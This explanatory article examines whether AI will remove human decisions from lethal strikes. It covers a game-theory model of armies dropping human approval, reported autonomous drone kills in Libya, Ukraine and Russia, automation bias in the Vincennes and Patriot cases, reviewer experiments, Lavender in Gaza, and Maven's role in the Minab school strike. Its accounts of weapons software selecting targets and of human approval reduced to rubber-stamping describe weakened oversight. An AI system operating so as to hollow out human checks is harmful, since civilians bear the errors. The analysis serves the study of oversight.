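In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer give further military reasons to do without a link: an enemy has no link to disrupt or hijack, and the weapon loses no time waiting for commands. But nobody can recall such a weapon. Scientific American notes that jamming a swarm can also take away the operator's power to abort an attack, as well as to direct it.

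### The game of rivalry

Even if human approval puts an army at a disadvantage, whether the army drops it may depend on what its enemy does. In a simple game theory model, two rival armies, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval or remove it. An army that removes it while its rival keeps it gains 5 points from winning battles, and the rival loses 5. Any army that removes it loses 1 point for mistakes, such as strikes on civilians or its own troops. If both remove it, neither has an advantage, and each loses another 2 points for the risk that their weapons set off a larger fight. These values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

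| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −5, 4 |
| A removes approval | 4, −5 | −3, −3 |

Whatever B does, A scores higher by removing approval. A gets 4 instead of 0 if B keeps approval, and −3 instead of −5 if B removes it. B faces the same choice, so both remove approval and get −3, though both would have got 0 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who describe autonomous weapons as inevitable usually have something like it in mind.

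Changing the assumptions changes the result:

| Assumption changed | A's best reply if B keeps approval | A's best reply if B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Remove (4 against 0) | Remove (−3 against −5) |
| Removing approval wins no battles | Keep (0 against −1) | Keep (0 against −3) |
| Mistakes cost 6 | Keep (0 against −1) | Keep (−5 against −8) |
| The larger fight costs 6 | Remove (4 against 0) | Keep (−5 against −7) |
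| Removing approval gains only 1 against a slower rival, and mistakes cost 2 | Keep (0 against −1) | Remove (−4 against −5) |

Removing human approval is an army's best choice, whatever its rival does, only if doing so wins battles and if mistakes and escalation do little harm. When escalation would do great harm, each army would like to be the only one without human approval, but would rather keep it if its rival had already removed it.

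The last row resembles the position that Bob Work took in 2016, when he was US deputy defence secretary. According to Altmann and Sauer, he said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. Two governments that thought like this could keep human approval indefinitely, as long as each believed the other was doing so.

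Such a belief is hard to sustain, because the same drone can work with or without human approval. Official positions do not help much. China says it supports banning autonomous weapons, but according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), its proposed ban covers only weapons that are at once lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond human control. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside the ban. An American planner could reasonably infer that China wants to keep the option of using autonomous weapons, and a Chinese planner could infer the same about the United States, whose policy does not require human approval of each strike either.

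Armies also have their own reasons to avoid mistakes. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops faster than anyone could intervene, which gives commanders a reason to keep people involved. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call the idea that war pushes armies to deploy poorly controlled AI plausible but highly conditional. It depends on how much speed and capability an army loses by making its systems safe, and on whether that loss outweighs its preference for predictable weapons.

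Legal duties can also make the consequences of mistakes more serious. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, academics who reject the argument from inevitability, write in Asia Times that an adversary's conduct does not release a state from humanitarian law. They are right about the law, but it changes a government's incentives only if the government expects to face consequences for breaking it, which is partly why many states want a treaty.

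McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. Those incentives are strongest for a country whose survival is at risk. UNITED24 Media asks in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* how such a country should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. In the game, if the loss from being slower becomes much larger, the best reply to a rival that has removed human approval is to remove it too, unless the losses from mistakes and escalation also grow.

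The game treats removing human approval as one decision for a whole army, but armies decide weapon by weapon. Removing it from an interceptor that rams attack drones over open country offers a large gain, and the interceptor's mistakes usually do little harm. Mistakes by a munition that hunts people in a town do far more harm. Rivalry alone would therefore probably lead armies to remove approval from the interceptor well before the munition.

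### When two algorithms meet

Escalation is the hardest of these risks to estimate. Altmann and Sauer imagine a political crisis in which two countries keep swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software must react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because a side that waits may lose its drones before it can use them. A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could look like the start of an attack. If one swarm then fires, the other fires back, and a battle may be under way before anyone has examined the first signal. The two countries cannot test beforehand how their swarms would interact, because each keeps its software secret.

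A harmless version of this happened on Amazon in April 2011, when two booksellers' programs were pricing the same out-of-print biology book. One program set its price just below its competitor's, while the competitor set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Neither rule would have driven the price up alone, but together they raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent each round. At that rate a $50 book passes $23 million after 55 rounds, and this one reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened.

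Altmann and Sauer also discuss the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when computerised trading contributed to a sudden collapse on the New York Stock Exchange. Automatic "circuit breakers" halted trading and stopped the fall from spreading. An exchange can halt trading because it has authority over everyone who trades there, but nobody has comparable authority over two hostile states. Cold War officers had at least ten minutes to check a false alarm, but swarms a few kilometres apart would not leave that much time.

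In a clash like this, nobody would be in control of the war. But Altmann and Sauer argue mainly from analogy, and no war is known to have started this way. Russia and Ukraine have tested autonomous drones against each other, but they were already fighting at full intensity. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the mechanism would not operate if only one side had such weapons. Distance matters too, because two fleets a day's sailing apart, beyond the range of each other's missiles, gain nothing by reacting in a tenth of a second.

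Governments could also build circuit breakers of their own. A swarm's software might allow the drones to dodge but forbid them to fire across a border until a person gives the order. The country would risk losing some drones so that people still decide whether to go to war. *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation*, in the Australian military journal The Forge, warns that a government could mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests reducing that risk through an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about such systems.

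### What did the Kargu-2 do in Libya?

Claims that weapons have already killed people without human approval often begin with Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. The UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) reported that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down the retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

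The panel described the weapons' programming but did not identify any strike that a Kargu-2 made without an operator, or anyone killed by one. The experts quoted by Rešlová in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the ICRC's online casebook, disagree about how much to infer. Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, thought the report heavily implied that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, agreed that a Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said nobody knew whether that had happened. He also noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

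The manufacturer, STM, had advertised that the drone's machine-learning software could respond to targets such as vehicles and people. After the UN report, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities in its advertising and a political reason to understate them afterwards. Kallenborn also observed that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not a person is flying it. The Libyan case is therefore evidence that such a weapon was probably present, but not that it selected anyone as a target.

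### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine has produced better evidence, though much of it comes from armies and manufacturers with something to promote.

| Weapon | Evidence by early December 2026 | Last known human choice about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Drones with terminal guidance | Large-scale use | An operator picks the individual target |
| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | A drone maker's account of one test | Where and when to launch |
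| Russian Molniya drones, 2026 | Wreckage that Ukraine examined, some of which reporters saw | The site to attack |
| Ukrainian interceptors, 2026 | Official and press accounts of combat trials | Not clear from the published figure |
| Ukrainian ground robot, 2026 | A brigade's claim of one kill | Not clear from the claim |

The earliest claimed killings by fully autonomous Ukrainian drones took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, but the claim became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in "Terminator mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. If that is accurate, people chose the place and time, and software chose the victims.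 Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treated the report as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy had an interest in the story as a drone supplier speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event, so his account needs confirmation from a less interested source.

Stronger evidence comes from a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, based largely on Ukrainian officials and experts who had studied the wreckage of several small winged drones called Molniyas. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. In the wreckage, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that sells for a few hundred dollars.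 *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets.

The computer was unencrypted, so investigators could view the stored terrain images that helped the drone stay on course, and the code, which they said showed the kinds of target it was trained to recognise. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular site, such as a petrol station, and that software picks the exact point to hit, perhaps a propane tank, as the drone approaches.

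This is the best-documented case so far of AI making the final choice in an attack that killed people, but the evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed computers in two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The software's choice also may not have affected who died. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, says the drone crashed into a wall while trying to reach the petrol station and its debris killed the three civilians.

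The operator still made the most important choice, to attack a petrol station in a city. Software that picks one tank within a site has about as much leeway in choosing a target as a submunition that picks one vehicle in a column. Someone worried about civilians might object more to the operator's decision than to the software's.

Meduza reports that machine vision has otherwise worked at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Ukraine says Russia has been testing the more autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-held Crimea that choose targets on their own. By late August there were no reports of deaths from those tests.

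Air defence has gone further in automating the whole sequence. In June 2026 Fedorov, then still in office, announced interceptor drones that could bring down Shaheds by themselves, according to РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "Шахеди" (відео перехоплення)* (2026). A company in Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, developed the system. Богапов (2026), in *ШI-перехоплення*, reported that it automates 95 per cent of an interception and had passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region. That figure measures how much of the work the system does, not how much authority it has. If the remaining 5 per cent includes the order to attack, a person still approves the engagement. Either way, the intended target carries no people, and the game of rivalry predicts that armies will remove human approval early from weapons of this kind.

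The word "robot" can also be misleading. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukraine's 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade said in November 2026 that one of its ground robots had shot down a jet-powered Shahed. About a third of these drones had evaded interception in October, so Ukraine badly needed new ways to stop them. But an operator in a shelter may still aim and fire an uncrewed vehicle's weapon, and the brigade's claim is not evidence that the robot made any decision itself.

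### Targets that stay where they are

Many attacks involve none of these pressures. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles struck the Abqaiq and Khurais oil facilities in Saudi Arabia, temporarily halving the country's oil output. According to Scientific American, the drones were probably not fully autonomous. Each appears to have flown hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that somebody entered before launch.

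An oil plant does not move, so the planners lost nothing by thinking for another day. A planner who spent a 40-hour week on 25 aim points would have 96 minutes for each, compared with three seconds for the operator facing forty drones. Jamming a command link would not have stopped the attack, because a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates needs no instructions on the way. False satellite signals might have sent it off course, however. The same is true of most strikes on bridges, runways, factories and headquarters. When staff have only seconds to consider a fixed target, the reason is usually that their commander wants to hit many targets, often from a list that software has produced.

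Moving targets fall in between. If a mobile missile launcher parks for 20 minutes and a drone finds it after five, an officer may have ten minutes to decide and still leave five for the strike. She loses that time if the request has to pass through three headquarters, but the army can fix this by letting someone closer to the front approve the strike.

The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was also a fixed target. Whoever sent the Molniya could take as long as they liked to decide whether to attack it, and could have studied pictures of the site beforehand, so speed did not force them to leave the final choice to software. They more likely did so because an operator cannot correct a drone's aim when it arrives if it has no radio link.

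## Does a person who must approve each strike really decide?

Nobody can check forty drones in two minutes, but planners who attack bridges, factories and headquarters often have hours, so armed forces can promise that a person will approve each of those strikes. But a person can approve a strike without really deciding on it. If an officer would approve whatever appeared on her screen, the same strikes would go ahead without her. She decides only if she would refuse a bad proposal, which requires her to notice that it is bad.

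### Why a mostly reliable machine is hard to supervise

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a bus because the software labels it a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when an officer doesn't check the area around a real launcher because her screen doesn't show the clinic that has opened beside it.

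More accurate machines can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A hypothetical example may show why. Suppose that one proposal in 200 is wrong, and that an officer receives 100 proposals a day, each of which takes ten minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours a day and find, on average, one mistake every two days. Most people would soon start to skim, and because nearly all the proposals are right, skimming would seem to work.

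Quiet periods add to the problem. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, lists monotony, fatigue, boredom and long stretches with few critical decisions among the causes of complacency. The psychologist Norman Mackworth found a similar effect in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more of the double steps after the first half-hour.

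An alert reviewer may still have no independent information to check the proposal against. If one database supplies both the proposed target and the evidence on her screen, the two will agree even when the database is wrong. Petrov, by contrast, knew things about the Soviet warning satellites that were not in their signal.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, followed the plane. About seven minutes after take-off the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

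An official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found from the ship's data recordings that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part in the incident, because the crew expected an attack.

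Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, where a person rejects a machine's output and substitutes a worse judgment. This is the opposite of automation bias. They write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner. That slightly overstates its role, since it displayed the readings and left the crew to interpret them. It also displayed them badly, because the ship's large screens did not show altitude beside each aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changing that. The passengers would still have been safer if the crew had relied more on the data and less on their own impression.

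American Patriot missile crews made the reverse mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The Patriot's software had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

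The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot batteries operated largely automatically. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing the radars, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. John Hawley, the army psychologist who led efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance afterwards, also describes a mixture of human and machine causes in a report for CNAS.

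In both cases, people had the authority to hold fire, but in the minutes or seconds available they had no way to find out which of their beliefs was false.

More operators are now in this position. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems, examines the best-known failures, and cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defences of this general kind. As software took over detecting, tracking and classifying aircraft, operators kept little more than the last step. In the University of Hertfordshire's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050*, Bode and Watts call the resulting role "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex". An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours, then have to judge a classification without understanding how the software reached it, having a full picture of the surroundings or having time to think. They conclude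 that automation has, under some conditions, already made human control over specific decisions to use force essentially meaningless.

Their method is better at showing how control fails than how often it fails, because they looked closely at disasters, and a crew that rightly refuses to fire seldom prompts an inquiry.

### What 9,000 adults and 236 cadets did with AI advice

Researchers can also count refusals in experiments. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could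 then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described that adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

When the adviser was an AI, the people least familiar with AI changed their answer in an estimated 19 per cent of rounds, compared with 29 per cent for the moderately familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. On a broader index that included knowledge and experience of AI, the figures were 20, 25 and 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. They suggest that people come to trust AI when they know a little about it, then learn its limits as they become more familiar with it.

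These percentages count every change of mind, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure all reliance on advice, not just excessive reliance. Participants also got only about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than a coin toss, so they had good reason to take advice. Familiarity with AI made a real difference, but the factors in Horowitz and Kahn's models together explained very little of the variation in who switched.

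In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could verify the answer from the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
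| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated for rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested. They switched about as often with an AI adviser (6.5 per cent of rounds) as with a human one (6.1 per cent), so much of what looks like deference to machines may be the deference people ordinarily show a colleague.

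Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That comparison is doubtful because the published count of 516 easier rounds with AI advice seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 520 rounds with AI advice, whether or not their first answers were right.

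The result on wrong advice is more secure, and it is encouraging for people who think training can make approval meaningful. But it does not prove that training was the cause, because West Point selects its cadets, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The task also leaves out most of what makes supervision hard. It covered ten aircraft in twelve minutes, which is too short for people to get bored, and it could not detect errors of omission. Participants also had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, whereas an officer working through a target list usually sees the machine's answer first.

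### A thousand proposals, a hundred of them wrong

Small differences in how often reviewers catch errors have large effects when software proposes many targets. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. One reviewer catches half of the errors and another catches a tenth. Suppose also, for simplicity, that neither rejects a valid target.

| | Wrong proposals | Stopped by the reviewer | Wrong strikes | Share of all strikes that are wrong |
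|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Reviewer catches a tenth | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Reviewer catches half | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Better data halve the errors; reviewer catches a tenth | 50 | 5 | 45 | 4.5% |

The weaker reviewer approved every strike that went ahead, as the rules require, but barely changed the result. The better one prevents mistaken attacks on 40 more sites, but 50 wrong strikes still go ahead. A government could truthfully say of either campaign that a human made the final decision on every strike. An outsider could not tell from the approval rates, 99 per cent and 95 per cent, which reviewer was careful without knowing how many proposals were wrong.

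The last row gives a reason to look beyond the person who approves each strike. Cleaning up the data before the software uses them saves slightly more sites than replacing a poor reviewer with a good one. A second reviewer who also caught half the errors could cut the wrong strikes from 50 to 25, but not if both reviewers trusted the same faulty information. The same limit applies to two officers at a missile launch.

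The number of wrong strikes also depends on how many are proposed. At the same error rate, the better reviewer would let through five wrong strikes from 100 proposals. An army that uses software to find ten times as many targets can therefore hit ten times as many wrong ones, even if its reviewers are just as careful.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known allegation that human approval was only a formality concerns the war in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, cited anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who described an AI system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. According to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Before the war, the army had permitted assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to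 be a senior Hamas operative (Fortune, 2024).

The excerpt published by Longreads (2024) says officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking that the target was male. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* adds that the army knew the system made what it regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

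If all of that is accurate, the check could hardly have worked even with more time. It would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or a man who shared a militant's name. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. A tenth of those names would be 3,700 people, though nobody has established how many of the people marked were later attacked by the army.

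The Israeli army rejected the account. In a statement quoted by IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it called some of the claims baseless and denied using an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives". It said its tools help analysts gather and analyse intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, also think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

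The dispute is partly about how much a junior officer did, and outsiders cannot settle it from anonymous testimony and an official denial. But in both Abraham's account and Kahn and colleagues' correction, senior people decided how much error was acceptable and how much checking to require, so if the individual approvals were a formality, someone with authority had allowed that.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

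The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage with machine learning, as Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The company Palantir developed it into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data in one display. The system can rank targets and suggest which unit should strike them and with what weapon, but it is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Since late 2024 it has also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

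Maven's use in combat predates the war with Iran. According to Airwars, a British organisation that investigates civilian casualties, US Central Command's technology chief said in 2024 that the software had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working without it. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as poor visibility. Developers have changed the system substantially since then, so Maven's figures may not describe the version that planners used in 2026.

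On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

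A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long each review took. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, says that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites beforehand. With thousands of targets, that might still be only an hour or so for each. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had exceedingly little time for review. Neither government has published a figure for review time.

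### The school in Minab

That first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016, and that the school later had a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. As of late November the Pentagon had not released its investigation.

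Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously. In March they told The New York Times that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. Central Command officers had worked out the coordinates from old data that labelled the building as a military target. The officials blamed ordinary human error and thought new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. In July, sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. CNN's report, as carried by KEYT, gives "expediency" as the reason. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the platform staff used to prepare targets had displayed alerts telling them to verify the information again. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon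 why it had ignored an analyst's concerns and left the school on the list for years.

AI's role in the strike is still disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on an older target list. Both may be right, since Maven could have moved an outdated database entry up a new list, and people could then have approved it.

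On that version of events, the error did not originate with the machine, and armies have made the same one without AI. In 1999 the CIA used old maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the American strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, deferring to its label much as a reviewer defers to software.

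AI may have changed how many old labels an army can act on before anyone examines them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

If CNN's sources are right, the warnings worked, and a person decided to set them aside across a set of targets. Whoever approved the strike on the school probably made no judgment about the school itself. The United States chose the day the war began, so it was not forced to rush and could have left out sites with stale records until somebody had looked at a recent picture.

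### Giving reviewers a chance to say no

Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab, according to *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and refresh planned targets before a strike. This is probably an improvement, since software can compare 13,000 records with recent images without the lapses that boredom causes in people. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, and a reviewer may come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site is safe to attack, which would be an error of omission.

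Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs for preventing this make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. For example, a screen could show the reviewer a recent image and ask what she sees before revealing the software's label. It could also display the age of each piece of evidence.

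JAPCC recommends simulated events and regular practice to keep operators alert. Airports already do this with baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. An army could plant 20 false targets in a queue of proposed strikes, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from striking them. If a reviewer stopped only two, her commander would know that she was catching about a tenth of the errors. Planted errors would not resemble every real one, so it would still matter to check the results of strikes afterwards, as Lewis advises. Without either check, an army cannot tell which row of the table applies to it.

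All of this takes time and staff, and armies adopted the software partly to save both. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. One person spending 20 seconds on each proposal can review 1,000 of them in less than six hours. At ten minutes each, the same review takes 167 hours, or 21 people working an eight-hour shift, which is more than the corps's entire team.

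## What does "meaningful human control" require?

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of a thousand proposed strikes can truthfully report that a person approved every strike. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt to require more than this. The phrase first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by the non-profit Article 36. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers have since defined it in different ways. A weapon can meet one definition and fail another, so whether AI will end human control depends partly on which definition is used.

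### Why "human control" was not enough

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and said this would be legal if the software properly assessed the requirements of humanitarian law.

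The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since somebody always sets the limits of a mission. But by that standard, an officer is in control even after sending a munition to find and attack people over 400 square kilometres for ten hours. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to exclude such cases, and asked for control over each "individual attack".

It set three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. One attack may include several objects, such as the tanks in a column, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to make further attacks that each need separate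 consideration.

Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, expanded the list for UN talks in Geneva. Article 36 (2016) starts from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, does not really control anything. The new list has four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
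- accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the surroundings;
- timely human judgment and action, with the potential to intervene in time;
- accountability, which extends to the people who build and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

Moyes also argued that a larger area or a longer flight means less control only when the places compared are equally complex, since a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a few streets.

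Moyes's legal argument concerns the word "attack". Humanitarian law requires a judgment about each attack but does not specify how large an attack can be. Suppose a munition carrier releases 30 submunitions over a district during one day. The commander must make 30 judgments if she treats each strike as an attack, but only one, in the morning, if she treats the whole day as a single attack. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would encourage the broader reading, and that national reviews of new weapons would offer no protection because the reviewers would apply the same stretched definition.

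Article 36 offered its elements as a way to organise the debate, without specifying how much information is adequate or how many hours are too many. Others have tried to set those thresholds.

### What must a commander know at launch?

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) starts from how armed forces already use weapons. Paul Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy. The paper argues that governments would never adopt a definition that outlawed weapons in uncontroversial use, and that such a definition would also miss whatever was new about autonomy.

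In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, take an active part in the decision with enough time to deliberate, and be able to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that a thrown rock cannot be recalled, and that since the invention of the catapult people have attacked targets they could not fully see.

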